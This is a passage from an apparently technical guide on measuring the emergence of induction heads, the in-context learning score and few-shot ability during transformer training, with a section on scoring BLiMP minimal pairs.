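The control is needed because models don't go straight from guessing to induction. The clearest evidence for this is in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024), where Edelman, Edelman and colleagues trained small two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains, random processes in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. Most chains had two or three symbols. Every sequence came from a new chain, so a model could learn that chain's rules only from the sequence itself.

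A model can use two strategies in this task. The simple one counts how often each symbol has appeared so far and ignores order. The better one counts how often each symbol has followed the current one. If the current symbol *i* has had *N* successors, and *c* of them were *j*, the best estimate of the probability that *j* comes next is (*c* + 1)/(*N* + *k*), where *k* is the number of symbols. This is a statistical version of induction, and the trained models implement it with the familiar two-layer circuit.

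The loss fell quickly, stayed almost flat for a long time at the level that simple counting would give, then fell quickly again. Edelman and colleagues also measured how far the model's predictions were from those of each strategy. The predictions were closest to simple counting during the plateau and moved towards the better strategy at the second drop. The second drop never occurred in one-layer models.

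In a random string, where each token occurs once per copy, counting symbols amounts to favouring the tokens already seen. Three symbols are far fewer than 50,257, so this is evidence only by analogy, but there is a reason to expect the same stage in pretraining. Olsson and colleagues note that one-layer language models contain simple copying heads, which raise the logits of tokens they attend to without any matching. These heads need no circuit across layers, and they make the model favour tokens already seen, which is the effect that the shuffled copy controls for.

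*In-Context Meta Learning Induces Multi-Phase Circuit Emergence* (Minegishi, Furuta et al., 2025) found a comparable stage in a different toy task. The model saw four pairs of an item and a label, then a new item, and had to work out from the pairs which of three labelling schemes applied. Accuracy settled at 30–40% while the model ignored the pairs, then at about 75%, and finally reached 100%. In the middle stage, the model attended to the labels without connecting them to their items. It could still reach about 75% because knowing which labels are present is enough to rule out some answers.

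The intermediate stage may also postpone induction. When Edelman and colleagues trained models on chains where simple counting is useless, the models learned the better strategy much faster and without a long plateau, even when tested on the original chains. The researchers write only that the simpler solution "may delay" the final one, but they drop the "may" in the abstract of a workshop version, *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*. If the same happens in pretraining, the onset of induction depends partly on how much a model can gain from just favouring recent words.

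### Why accuracy rises later than the attention scores

Aoyama and colleagues tracked four scores over the pretraining of a GPT-2 model with 125 million parameters: the best head's prefix-matching score, the best head's logit attribution, repeated-sequence accuracy and mean rank. All four changed abruptly at about the same time, but accuracy rose slightly later. Their explanation, which Qian and colleagues also gave for accuracy in general, is that accuracy doesn't reflect any improvement until the correct token is the most probable one.

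The delay can be long enough to produce a false negative. Judging by accuracy, the model in their run with batches of 512 sequences never learned to repeat a string, but its mean rank improved abruptly. That run lasted only about 1,900 updates, so accuracy might have risen with more training, but someone who looked only at accuracy would have recorded no onset.

Mean rank avoids the false negative, but the intermediate stage distorts it more than any other score. The onset laws fitted by Aoyama and colleagues may reflect this distortion. For Pythia's settings, they put the change in mean rank at a little over 300 updates, before the rise in prefix matching. An intermediate stage would produce this order, but the fit for mean rank is the loosest of the four, and the order reverses at small batch sizes. The loss gap between shuffled and repeated copies is a better whole-model score, because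 it changes gradually with the probability of the correct token and a tendency to favour seen tokens doesn't affect it. Like all scores based on outputs, it still depends on the readout.

A gradual rise in accuracy is also weak evidence that a circuit formed gradually. When Minegishi and colleagues repeated their experiment with several attention heads per layer, accuracy rose without clear steps because different heads took on different parts of the task in parallel. The attention scores of the individual heads still jumped.

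### How often and how reliably word pairs repeat

Induction heads form because repeating earlier token pairs helps a model predict its training text. Aoyama and colleagues directly varied how much this repetition helps. Their experiments also show what the scores look like in models that never acquire induction heads.

One experiment started with natural web text in chunks of 64 tokens and varied the share of chunks containing any repeated token pair. A higher share made the prefix-matching score climb more steeply and end higher, but had no significant effect on when the climb began. When only 30% of chunks had a repeated pair, no induction heads formed.

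For finer control, they defined two quantities. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the same sequence. Reliability is the share of those repeated tokens that are followed by the same token as before. In *fig owl jam nine elm oak fig owl elm oak*, four of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. Two of the four, the second *fig* and the second *elm*, are followed by the same token as before, so the reliability is 0.5.

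They then trained 60 two-layer models, one for each combination of ten frequencies from 0.01 to 0.9 and six reliabilities from 0.1 to 0.9. The text came from a random walk over the word-pair statistics of real web text, with the required repetition forced on the second half of each sequence. The final prefix-matching scores split the grid into a region with induction heads and one without. The fitted boundary, at a predicted score of 0.5, is

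reliability = 0.156 × frequency^−0.378

Induction heads need a reliability of 0.20 to form at a frequency of 0.5, 0.37 at a frequency of 0.1, and 0.89 at a frequency of 0.01. Reliability counts for more than twice as much as frequency in the fit. This is clearest in the grid when two models saw the same number of repeated pairs. Induction heads formed at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9, but not at a frequency of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.1. The model seems to learn little from a pattern that rarely holds, even when the pattern has many chances to occur.

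The boundary is not an absolute threshold for natural text. In their web text, sequences of 64 tokens have an average frequency of 0.17 and an average reliability of only 0.07, far below the boundary, but models with a context of 64 still formed induction heads on that text. The averages are probably misleading because reliability varies so widely between natural sequences that its standard deviation is larger than its mean. A minority of highly repetitive passages could supply most of the training signal, whereas the synthetic text has the same repetition rate throughout.

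Reliability also varies widely between corpora. In sequences of 1,024 tokens, with the GPT-2 tokenizer, it is 0.14 in that web text and 0.54 in The Pile, a mixed collection of web pages, code, papers and books. Onsets may therefore differ between models only because the models were trained on different corpora.

Across the 60 models, all four scores identify much the same region without induction heads, so each produces few false positives at the end of training. The scores agree less near the boundary of that region. Prefix matching and logit attribution switch sharply from low to high there, while accuracy changes gradually and can stay low in a model whose best head scores high on prefix matching and logit attribution. At the most repetitive setting, with both quantities set to 0.9, prefix matching is very strong but logit attribution is only moderate.

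In a further experiment, prefix-matching scores disagreed with the other measures. Aoyama and colleagues generated text from nine artificial sources. In six of them, each token affected which token came next, a property they call local dependency. The other three lacked this property, and the only order in their text was the repetition the researchers imposed. With frequency and reliability both at 0.9, models trained on text without local dependency had low prefix-matching scores but high logit attribution, high accuracy and good mean ranks. These models had learned to complete repeated pairs, although no head attended strongly to the position where an induction head should attend. Aoyama and colleagues leave the cause open and suggest that an alternative mechanism might be at work.

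This is a clear false negative for the prefix-matching score. It may never arise in ordinary pretraining, because natural language has strong local dependency, but it is still a reason to run a whole-model score alongside the attention scores, especially for models trained on unusual data. If a loss gap appears while every head's attention score stays at its floor, the model has the skill and the attention score failed to detect it.

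### Checking the scores against the weights

Olsson and colleagues tested their copying and prefix-matching scores against quantities computed from the weights alone, in small attention-only models. For copying, they used the matrix that links each attended token to the logits the head produces. Mostly positive eigenvalues in this matrix mean that attending to a token tends to raise that token's own logit. For prefix matching, they summed the eigenvalues of the part of a head's query–key comparison that runs through earlier previous-token heads. A large positive sum means that the head attends to positions whose preceding token equals the current token. Both attention-based scores correlated well with their weight-based counterparts. This is the strongest evidence that the scores track the circuit rather than a pattern that resembles it, but Olsson and colleagues didn't extend the comparison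 to large models.

The weight-based measure and the prefix-matching score could disagree in GPT-2, where Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a second way to build an induction head. An earlier head attends to the previous copy of the current token and retrieves its position. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends there. The weight-based measure would miss such a head because no previous-token head is involved, but the prefix-matching score would detect it because the attention ends up in the same place. Detecting the behaviour through either circuit is an advantage for dating the skill, but a difference in onset between GPT-2 and a model that cannot use the second route might reflect different circuits rather than different learning speeds.

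In their models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a small number of heads that scored well on prefix matching but below zero on copying. They call these "anti-copying" heads and leave their function open. The name may overstate what they do, because by the formula above, a head that neither favours nor suppresses the attended token scores about −0.85, so a negative score alone doesn't show suppression. To test for suppression, a researcher could check the attended token's logit before the negative values are set to zero. When dating an onset in a large model, the copying score of the head with the best prefix-matching score needs checking too, because that head may not be an induction head.

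### What outside replications add

The paper by Olsson and colleagues includes comments from two outside researchers who had looked for induction heads themselves. One of them, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reports on two-layer attention-only models. His team replaced a head's attention pattern with an idealised one and measured how much of the head's contribution survived. A score of 0% meant the loss was as bad as if the head had been removed, and 100% meant the loss was unchanged.

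For the previous-token head, perfect attention to the previous token recovered 99%. For the induction head, a pattern that attended only to exact matches of the current token, and otherwise to the first token, recovered about 65%. Also letting the head match on two preceding tokens recovered another 10%.

That leaves about a quarter of what the induction head does unexplained. Part of it may be looser matching, since Scherlis also reports that the head copies tokens with similar meanings to some extent. Repeated random tokens test exact repetition, which seems to be most but not all of what induction heads do in these small models. A head could keep improving at looser matching long after its prefix-matching score has levelled off.

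Tom Lieberum applied the two-part definition to public models and found likely induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, mostly from the middle layers onwards. He adds that a model easily learned induction on a synthetic dataset with a context of only four tokens, but the models that Aoyama and colleagues trained on natural text needed more than 16. Lieberum thinks the minimum context depends on how useful induction is for the data, which fits both results because natural text rarely repeats a pair within a few words.

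### Reporting the best head or the average head

A model with hundreds of heads yields hundreds of prefix-matching curves, but a paper usually shows only one. This is usually the score of the best head, the mean of the top 2% of heads, or the mean of all heads. Yin and Steinhardt compared these three measures across 12 fully trained models. As models grew, the best head's score rose a little while the mean of the top 2% fell, so whether larger models appear to have stronger induction heads depends on the measure used.

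The three also differ in how soon they rise when induction heads form. One perfect new head raises the mean of all heads by about 0.02 in the smallest Pythia model, which has 48 heads, and by about 0.001 in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, which has 1,024. Using the all-head mean would therefore place the onset later in the larger model even if both formed their first induction head at the same update. The mean of the top 2% has the same problem to a lesser degree, since it covers a single head in the first model and about 20 in the second.

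The best head's score rises soonest, so it is the natural choice for detecting when induction heads first appear. But it has a higher floor than a typical head, because the largest of 1,024 noisy scores is well above their average, and this effect grows with the number of heads. The floor should therefore be the highest score among the same model's heads at step 0, not the 0.014 for even attention.

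A best-head curve can also hide turnover. Some heads lose their induction score later in training, for example by turning into function vector heads, but the curve stays flat if another head takes over as the best. Counting the heads above a fixed threshold at each checkpoint reveals such changes. The count should cover every layer, because where induction heads form depends on the model's depth. Olsson and colleagues found them in the last layer of their small attention-only models, but mostly in the first half of their 24- and 40-layer models.

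## The in-context learning score: loss late in the context against loss early

The in-context learning score measures how much context helps a model predict ordinary documents, whereas tests on random strings only show whether it can copy. The score takes the least compute of the three tests, but it is the hardest to interpret because anything that makes late tokens easier to predict than early ones raises it.

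The name also causes confusion because "in-context learning" can mean either picking up a task from worked examples in the prompt, which few-shot accuracy measures, or predicting later tokens better than earlier ones. Olsson and colleagues based their score on the second meaning because it doesn't depend on a choice of tasks, and they expected the two abilities to correlate on average. Later experiments found that the two abilities depend largely on different attention heads.

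### Computing the score

The procedure has four steps:

1. Take 10,000 documents from the training distribution, cut each to 512 tokens, and use the same set for every checkpoint.
2. Run the checkpoint on each document and record the loss on every token.
3. Average over the documents at each position, which gives a list of 512 mean losses.
4. Subtract the mean loss at position 500 from the mean loss at position 50.

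Subtracting in this order makes a higher score mean a larger gain from context. Papers differ on the sign. Olsson and colleagues formally define the score in the opposite order, so improvement makes it more negative, but elsewhere in the same paper they describe it as the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th. Yin and Steinhardt use the positive version and call it the token-loss difference. A curve that falls from −0.15 to −0.4 in one paper can therefore show the same change as a curve that rises from 0.15 to 0.4 in another.

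Olsson and colleagues chose the 50th and 500th tokens "somewhat arbitrarily". The first 50 tokens are usually enough to identify a text's language and type, and the 500th is close to the end of a 512-token example. A model with a context shorter than 500 tokens has no score, so the measure can't be used on many of the small models that Aoyama and colleagues trained.

The score depends on the choice of documents. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, kept only documents long enough to fill the whole context and ran each one separately. If a script instead packs several short documents into one input, the 500th token may come just after a new document begins, and the score shrinks for reasons unrelated to the model. The score also depends on how repetitive the text is, so scores are comparable only if they come from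 the same documents. For example, a score of 0.4 on web pages doesn't indicate the same ability as 0.4 on code.

Even 10,000 documents leave some noise, because each contributes only one token per position. If single-token losses have a standard deviation of about 3 nats, the standard error is 0.03 nats at each position and about 0.04 for the difference. This error is small compared with a jump of 0.25 nats, but it could hide a slow drift of 0.05. Reusing the same documents across checkpoints helps, as it does with random strings.

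### Windows and the full loss curve

Averaging over a window of positions reduces the noise further. Kapl and colleagues subtract the mean loss at positions 490 to 510 from the mean at positions 40 to 60. With 21 positions in each window, the standard error could fall from 0.04 to about 0.01, though it would fall somewhat less if neighbouring losses are correlated. Aoyama and Wilcox use positions 40 to 60 and 450 to 550. The model has already computed the losses at all these positions, so there is little reason to use single positions in new work.

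Olsson and colleagues also plot the mean loss for every position at every checkpoint as a heatmap, which gives much more detail than the score. It shows how a single checkpoint's loss falls with position and how the loss at a single position falls during training. They then plot the slope of the loss with respect to the natural logarithm of the position. The logarithm suits the data because the first few tokens of context help far more than the same number of tokens added later.

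The score is the total fall along this slope between positions 50 and 500. That range contains 3.3 doublings of the context, so a score of 0.4 means each doubling cuts the loss by 0.12 nats on average, while a score of 0.15 means a cut of only 0.045 nats. In the heatmaps, the loss largely stops improving around token 50 until induction heads form, after which it continues to improve at later tokens. This is good evidence that the jump in the score doesn't come from the choice of positions.

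In other settings, the choice of positions can change the result. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) covers a transformer that learns linear regression from examples in its context. If the rule has *D* unknown coefficients, roughly the first *D* examples identify the rule, and further examples only reduce the error from noise. The researchers therefore compute an early score for the first *D* examples and a late score for the rest. During one stage of training, the early score improved while the late score got worse. The late score later levelled off around step 23,000, but the early score kept improving until the end of training, so a score based on a single pair of positions would have given one date for two different developments.

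### The jump that Olsson and colleagues found

Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 models with 1 to 40 layers. In every model with more than one layer, the score rose abruptly early in training, from below 0.15 nats to roughly 0.4. This rise happened in the same window as the bump in the loss curve and the formation of induction heads. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

Two details strengthen this result. The window didn't line up with any scheduled change in weight decay or the learning rate. All models in a series saw the same text in the same order, so an unusual stretch of text could have caused the jump, but small models trained only on books jumped in the same way. However, each model had only one training run. The researchers also used the slope of the score itself to mark the window in their plots, so the window isn't independent evidence of when the change happened.

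Context already helps a little before the jump, and in one-layer models throughout training, so the score's floor is above zero. This is probably partly because even one-layer models have simple copying heads. A rise from 0.05 to 0.12 is therefore weak evidence of induction.

### What a difference hides

Very different models can have a score of 0.4. The first two rows of the table show successive checkpoints of an invented model, and the other two show its possible later states.

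| State of the model | Loss at 50 | Loss at 500 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 3.2 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| Later checkpoint | 2.7 | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| Later checkpoint, damaged | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| After much more training | 2.5 | 2.2 | 0.3 |

Between the first two checkpoints, the loss falls by half a nat at both positions, so the score doesn't change. This improvement is larger than the entire gain from context, so the later checkpoint predicts better after 50 tokens of context than the earlier one did after 500.

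The third row shows how damage can raise the score, as happened when Olsson and colleagues removed heads other than induction heads. Damage to a model's ordinary predictions raises the loss at both positions, but less at position 500, where there is more text to copy from. In the example, damage adds 0.3 nats at position 50 and 0.2 at position 500, so a worse model gets a higher score. Damage doesn't always raise the score. Kapl and colleagues duplicated layers partway through training to make a model deeper, and immediately after one such step a 1.7-billion-parameter model scored about −0.72, meaning that it briefly predicted late tokens worse than early ones.

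The model in the last row has the lowest score, although it is the best in the table at both positions. This happened in practice with the three 3-billion-scale models that Kapl and colleagues trained. Their scores fell over training because loss fell more on early tokens than on late ones, even as the models got better at tasks given through worked examples.

The same experiments include a model that applies one block of eight layers twice, so it has fewer separate weights than the ordinary model it was compared with. It had a higher score than the ordinary model, but also a higher loss, even at the end of a 4,096-token context. Its loss fell more over the context largely because it started higher. Kapl and colleagues warn that the loss in either window can change the score, and they plot the two losses separately, as anyone who reports the score should.

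### The flat score after the jump

After the jump, the score in Olsson and colleagues' models stayed near 0.4 for the rest of training. It was about the same for every size, from two-layer models to one with 13 billion parameters. This is surprising, since larger models are generally thought to be much better at using context.

The gain still varied only slightly with model size when the researchers compared the last token of the full 8,192-token context with various earlier tokens. For some choices of earlier token, small models gained a little more than large ones.

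The loss curves by position give a partial answer. Larger models have a lower loss at every position, but most of their advantage appears within the first ten tokens. After that, their curves run almost parallel to those of smaller models, so subtracting the loss at position 500 from the loss at position 50 cancels this early advantage. Olsson and colleagues suggest that a larger model's knowledge of the world lets it infer more from a short opening, so the rest of the text adds less.

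Equal gains also aren't necessarily equally hard to achieve. A small model can lower its loss by catching obvious repetitions, while a large model that already predicts those tokens well has to find subtler clues to gain the same 0.4 nats. This makes the result less strange, but, as the researchers acknowledge, it doesn't explain why greater ability and greater difficulty should balance so exactly. The later decline that Kapl and colleagues observed suggests that the balance isn't a general law. It may depend on the data, the length of training or the design of the model.

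A flat score doesn't show when a model's mechanisms for learning from context stopped changing, because new ones could form during the flat period and replace old ones. Olsson and colleagues therefore consider the case for induction heads stronger at the time of the jump than at the end of training.

### Smeared keys

To test whether induction heads cause the jump, Olsson and colleagues blended each token's key with the previous token's key. In these "smeared key" models, the key at position *j* is

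new key(*j*) = *s* × key(*j*) + (1 − *s*) × key(*j* − 1)

where *s* is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns during training. If *s* is near 0, the key for *owl* in *fig owl jam fig* is almost entirely the key for *fig*. A later *fig* that looks for a matching key then finds *owl*, which is the right token to copy.

The researchers trained one- and two-layer models with smeared keys, alongside ordinary models trained in the same way. If induction heads cause the jump, one-layer models with smeared keys should have it too, and deeper ones might have it earlier. If induction heads are only one of several causes, part of the rise might come early and the rest at the usual time. The results matched the first prediction.

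This is the best evidence that the score and induction heads are causally linked during training, because intervening on one also shifted the other. The intervention isn't perfectly specific, though, since smeared keys let a head use the previous token for any purpose, not just induction. The experiment also included no models with more than two layers.

### Removing heads from small models

A more direct approach is to delete a head from a trained model and recompute the score. Olsson and colleagues did this more than 50,000 times, covering the heads of their small models across the saved snapshots. Their method takes two runs per head:

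1. Run the model normally and save the attention weights of all heads.
2. Run it again with the chosen head's output set to zero, and force every head to use its saved attention weights.

Reusing the saved attention weights prevents the deletion from changing where later heads attend. Deleting a previous-token head would normally break the induction heads that rely on it, but here they keep attending to the right tokens. The method therefore measures the contribution of the head that carries the answer forward, but not that of the head that helped find it. To measure the importance of the whole circuit, a researcher should let the attention weights change.

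In attention-only models, induction heads accounted for almost all of the gain from context from the start of the jump until the end of training. The method suits these models well because, with attention weights fixed, the heads' contributions add together, apart from a final rescaling.

The results are harder to interpret in models that also have MLP layers, which process each position separately between the attention layers. Removing a head can disturb an MLP layer even if the head did nothing useful there. An MLP layer might also draw on two heads but work almost as well with one, so that removing either one alone has little effect and both look unimportant. In one six-layer model with MLPs, removing an induction head moved the score in the opposite direction from usual, and nobody has explained why. Olsson and colleagues regard the evidence from these models as only suggestive. They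 ran no such tests on their larger models, partly because the compute required grows faster than model size, since a larger model has more heads to remove and each run takes more compute.

### Learning to compose layers as a shared cause

Olsson and colleagues also suggest that the jump may instead occur because the model learns at that point how to make one layer use the output of another. Induction heads need this ability, but so would many other mechanisms that use context. Induction heads would then appear at the same time as the jump without causing most of it. In a large model, with many more heads, these other mechanisms could together matter more than induction.

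The smeared-key result counts against this explanation for one-layer models. A one-layer model has no second attention layer to compose with, yet its score jumped once its keys allowed induction. The result doesn't settle the question for deep models, where both explanations predict the same curves. Separating them would require blocking induction in a deep model while leaving layer composition intact.

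### Few-shot accuracy depends on different heads

The broader claim, that induction heads also explain how models learn tasks from examples, has held up less well. Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose output compactly encodes the task that the examples demonstrate. They studied 12 fully trained models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven from the Pythia family, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2.

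They scored each head as a function vector head in three steps:

1. Average the head's output over many prompts that demonstrate a task, such as giving the opposite of a word.
2. Shuffle the answers in those prompts, so that the examples no longer demonstrate the task.
3. Replace the head's output on a shuffled prompt with the average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.

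The top 2% of heads by function vector score and the top 2% by induction score are mostly different heads. In seven of the 12 models they don't overlap at all, and in the other five the overlap is 5–15%. But the two scores are related. A typical function vector head ranks at about the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa.

Because of that correlation, the results of a simple removal experiment can be misleading. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the heads with the highest induction scores, few-shot accuracy fell more than when they removed random heads, but some of the removed heads were also good function vector heads. They therefore repeated the test, removing the top induction heads except any in the top 2% for function vectors, and then did the reverse. They replaced each removed head's output with its average rather than with zero, which disturbs the rest of the model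 less. They removed between 1% and 20% of heads and measured accuracy on 19 tasks that had not been used to identify the function vector heads, with ten worked examples in each prompt.

With exclusion, removing induction heads from models above a billion parameters hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads still hurt it badly, and the gap between the two effects widened with model size. In the smallest model, removing either kind of head hurt accuracy about equally.

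By contrast, in models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected the in-context learning score more than removing function vector heads did, although the difference shrank as models grew. Below 160 million parameters, removing either kind had no clearly greater effect than removing random heads. This seems to conflict with the strong effects that Olsson and colleagues found in small models, but the methods differed. Olsson and colleagues removed single heads and kept the attention weights fixed, mostly in models trained for the purpose, while this experiment removed groups of heads and let the attention weights change.

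Kapl and colleagues found the same contrast in their 3-billion-scale models, and their loss curves by position help explain it. After the first few tokens, removing function vector heads raised the loss by a similar amount at most positions, while the increase from removing induction heads grew with position. In the ordinary model, removing function vector heads raised the loss more even late in the context, yet removing induction heads lowered the score more. This is because an equal increase in loss at positions 50 and 500 cancels in the subtraction. The larger drop in the score therefore shows that the contribution of induction heads depends more on position, not that they matter more for prediction.

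### When the two kinds of head appear

Yin and Steinhardt also tracked both kinds of head through eight checkpoints of each Pythia model. Induction scores rose sharply at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and then levelled off or declined slightly. Function vector scores began to rise at around step 16,000 and kept rising until the end. Both step counts are rough because there were only eight checkpoints, but the spacing between checkpoints is too small to account for a sixteenfold gap.

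Many heads changed role. They had high induction scores early on, about as high as those of the heads that stayed induction heads, and then lost them as their function vector scores rose. No head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt offer two explanations:

- Induction heads are an early version of function vector heads. The model learns the simpler mechanism first, and it helps the model to find the better one. This fits the one-way change, but not the function vector heads that never had a high induction score.
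- The heads that seem to change role actually perform several functions at once, and their induction score falls as their attention spreads over more of them. This fits the correlation between the scores. It doesn't easily explain why removing function vector heads with low induction scores does so much harm.

They favour neither outright. Removing heads from finished models cannot decide the question, because it shows only what those models rely on at the end of training. Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the same time as induction heads appeared, long before function vector scores began to rise. Induction heads may therefore have contributed to early few-shot accuracy, even though the finished models barely need them for it.

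### Training a model without a reason to copy

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) ran the most informative test of this possibility in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. They trained two one-billion-parameter models on 41.7 billion tokens, using Pythia's settings. They trained one model normally. For the other, they excluded from the loss every token that induction could have predicted, meaning that the token and the one before it had already appeared as a pair in the context. In *fig owl jam fig owl*, this rule excludes the second *owl* but not the second *fig*, because *jam fig* is a new pair. The rule excluded 31.7% of all tokens.

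At step 5,000, the normal model completed repeated random strings with 93.7% accuracy and the altered model with only 13.3%. A third model, whose training omitted the loss on the same number of randomly chosen tokens, reached 93.5%, so the altered model's low accuracy came from which tokens were excluded, not how many. In the normal model, 12 of the 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8 at some point, compared with only one in the altered model, whose score rose gradually.

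The altered model's in-context learning score never jumped, and it got worse over training. But the model's few-shot accuracy appeared at about the same time as the normal model's, on tasks such as translating a word or naming a country's capital. At the end of training, average accuracy over 34 such tasks was 19.5% for the altered model and 20.6% for the normal one. When the examples could not include the correct answer, the altered model scored 22.1% and the normal model 15.1%, so part of the normal model's few-shot accuracy came from repeating answers it had just seen.

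This is strong evidence that a jump in the score isn't necessary for learning tasks from examples. Such learning may still need some induction, because the altered model kept some weak prefix matching. The results also come mainly from one training run per condition, although two more seeds and a 2.8-billion-parameter comparison showed similar trends. Accuracy on many of the tasks was low.

The altered model was trained to predict only tokens that did not complete a repeated pair, which encouraged it to learn that pairs don't repeat. Of its ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, six lowered the probability of the correct token. The fall in its score on ordinary text therefore reflects active avoidance of repetition as well as a missing skill, so the score isn't a fair estimate of how a model that only lacked induction would do.

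### Scoring only tokens that the model cannot copy

Şahin and colleagues suggest a better comparison, which requires no change to training. They compute the same difference, but only on documents where induction could predict neither the 50th nor the 500th token. On these documents the normal model's score didn't jump, and the two models scored about the same. So in ordinary text, the jump seems to come mainly from tokens that complete a repeated pair.

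The filter is easy to apply to saved losses because it only requires checking, at each of the two positions, whether the token and the one before it appeared as a pair earlier in the document. If the score uses windows of positions, the script can drop single positions instead of whole documents. Şahin and colleagues also tried a stricter filter that counts similar tokens as matches, such as the same word with and without a leading space, since a model can copy those too.

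The level of the filtered score is hard to interpret. Far more pairs have had a chance to repeat by position 500 than by position 50, so the filter removes more of the easy tokens at position 500. The remaining tokens are unusually hard, and some are ones where an induction head predicts the wrong token. Comparing filtered scores from different checkpoints is safer than comparing a filtered score with an ordinary one. If the ordinary score jumps between checkpoints and the filtered score doesn't, copying is the likely cause. If both jump, the model has probably also learned to use context in some other way.

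### What a rise in the score can date

When a model with several layers is trained on ordinary text, a sharp early rise in the score is a reasonable estimate of when copying starts to help prediction. The smeared-key and masking experiments both support this interpretation. It is still worth checking that the rise comes from a falling loss at position 500 rather than a rising loss at position 50, and that the same checkpoints begin to complete repeated random strings.

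Aoyama and Wilcox found that Pythia's score rose most between 1 and 2 billion tokens, alongside the formation of induction heads. Pythia has no checkpoints between those two points (steps 512 and 1,000), so the two changes may not have been simultaneous. Kapl and colleagues saved their 3-billion-scale models every 2,000 steps, or 4.7 billion tokens, and acknowledge that this spacing misses the first formation of induction heads. The law of Aoyama and colleagues would put that formation at about 315 updates for those settings. Kapl and colleagues' curves can therefore show the later decline in the score but not the rise before it.

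The score doesn't show when a model becomes able to learn a task from examples. Few-shot accuracy kept improving in Pythia long after induction heads had formed, and it appeared in a model whose score never jumped. This ability needs its own test, preferably one in which the correct answer never appears among the examples. The score also doesn't show when function vector heads form, because removing them changes the loss by similar amounts early and late in the context. Combining the score with other measures can divide training into stages, but a later plateau or decline in the score alone doesn't mark the start or end of any particular skill.

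## Building and scoring minimal pairs for syntax

Minimal pairs take more work to build than the other two datasets because they require thousands of sentence pairs that differ in grammar and in as little else as possible. A script can score each pair by comparing two probabilities, but there are several ways to make that comparison, and they give opposite results on some pairs.

### The construction of BLiMP

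Warstadt and colleagues wrote a template for each of BLiMP's 67 paradigms and used a script to fill the templates from a vocabulary of more than 3,000 entries. Each entry has labels for features such as number, gender and the kinds of object a verb can take, so the script can find words that fit together. The two sentences in a pair have the same number of entries and differ in at most one. Some entries contain two words, such as *drop by*, so a few pairs differ in length.

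The paradigms belong to 12 groups, from agreement to island effects. An island is a part of a sentence that a question word cannot leave. English doesn't allow *which* to move to the front without *bikes*, as it does in the last pair below. *Ever*, in the second pair, is a negative polarity item, a word that needs a negation, a question or something similar nearby.

| Group | Acceptable | Unacceptable | 5-gram | GPT-2 | People |
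|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | These casseroles disgust Kayla. | These casseroles disgusts Kayla. | 60.3% | 89.0% | 90.9% |
| Negative polarity items | The truck has clearly tipped over. | The truck has ever tipped over. | 45.5% | 78.9% | 88.1% |
| Island effects | Which bikes is John fixing? | Which is John fixing bikes? | 57.2% | 70.6% | 84.9% |

The percentages are accuracies for the whole group. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and Graichen and colleagues found that the best transformers now match or beat people in 7 of 11 groups.

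To check the labels, Warstadt and colleagues had 20 people judge five pairs from each paradigm. The majority agreed with the label on 96.4% of the pairs, while individual judgments agreed 88.6% of the time. Researchers usually compare models with the lower figure. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026), a review of research on syntax learning, suggests that the higher figure might be more accurate.

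BLiMP kept a paradigm if most annotators agreed with the label on at least four of the five pairs checked, and only two paradigms failed. This filter is loose, since a paradigm with faults in a fifth of its pairs would still pass about three times in four. Anyone using a single paradigm to date when a skill first appears should read a few dozen of its pairs first.

### Three scoring rules

A model passes a pair if the acceptable sentence gets the higher score. The score can be any of these:

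- whole-sentence score = the sum of the log probabilities of all tokens in the sentence
- per-token score = the same sum divided by the number of tokens
- score at the differing word = the log probability of that word, given the words before it

Warstadt and colleagues use the first rule. Perplexity, which many papers report, is the per-token score in another form, so a model passes the same pairs under either measure. The third rule works only when the two sentences start the same way and the differing word determines which one is acceptable.

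The first two rules can disagree if the sentences split into different numbers of tokens. Suppose that a tokenizer keeps *disgust* whole but splits *disgusts* into *disgust* and *s*. A checkpoint might then give these invented log probabilities, in nats:

| Token | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| These | −5 | −5 |
| casseroles | −12 | −12 |
| disgust | −8 | −8 |
| s | none | −3 |
| Kayla | −10 | −10 |
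| full stop | −1 | −1 |
| **Whole sentence** | **−36** | **−39** |
| **Per token** | **−7.2** | **−6.5** |

The checkpoint passes by 3 nats under the whole-sentence rule but fails under the per-token rule. It gave the wrong ending a probability of 5%, but that token was still easier to predict than the sentence's average token, so including it raised the average log probability. The whole-sentence rule has the opposite bias and favors sentences with fewer tokens, because every extra token lowers the sum.

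*Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) describes a compromise that divides the sum by ((5 + *T*)/6)^0.8, where *T* is the number of tokens. On this pair it gives −23.9 and −24.0, so the model barely passes. *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments* (2024) reports that differences in token count bias probability-based scores on BLiMP, and that this kind of length correction reverses the bias instead of removing it.

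Words split into several tokens also break the third rule. The probability of *disgusts* is the probability of *disgust* multiplied by the probability of *s* after it, so it can never be higher than the probability of *disgust*. Any model, even an untrained one, would therefore pass this pair and fail the reverse case, *This casserole disgusts Kayla*. Pairs are most likely to satisfy the rule when both forms are single tokens.

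When its conditions hold, the third rule has an advantage over scoring the whole sentence, which also counts the words after the one that differs. Warstadt and colleagues point out that a model could prefer *The cats are numerous* only because *are numerous* is a more common phrase than *is numerous*. They compared the rules on suitable parts of BLiMP and got similar averages, but scores differed for some groups of pairs. Transformer-XL, an older language model, did much worse on agreement and binding when they scored whole sentences.

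### The same rule at every checkpoint

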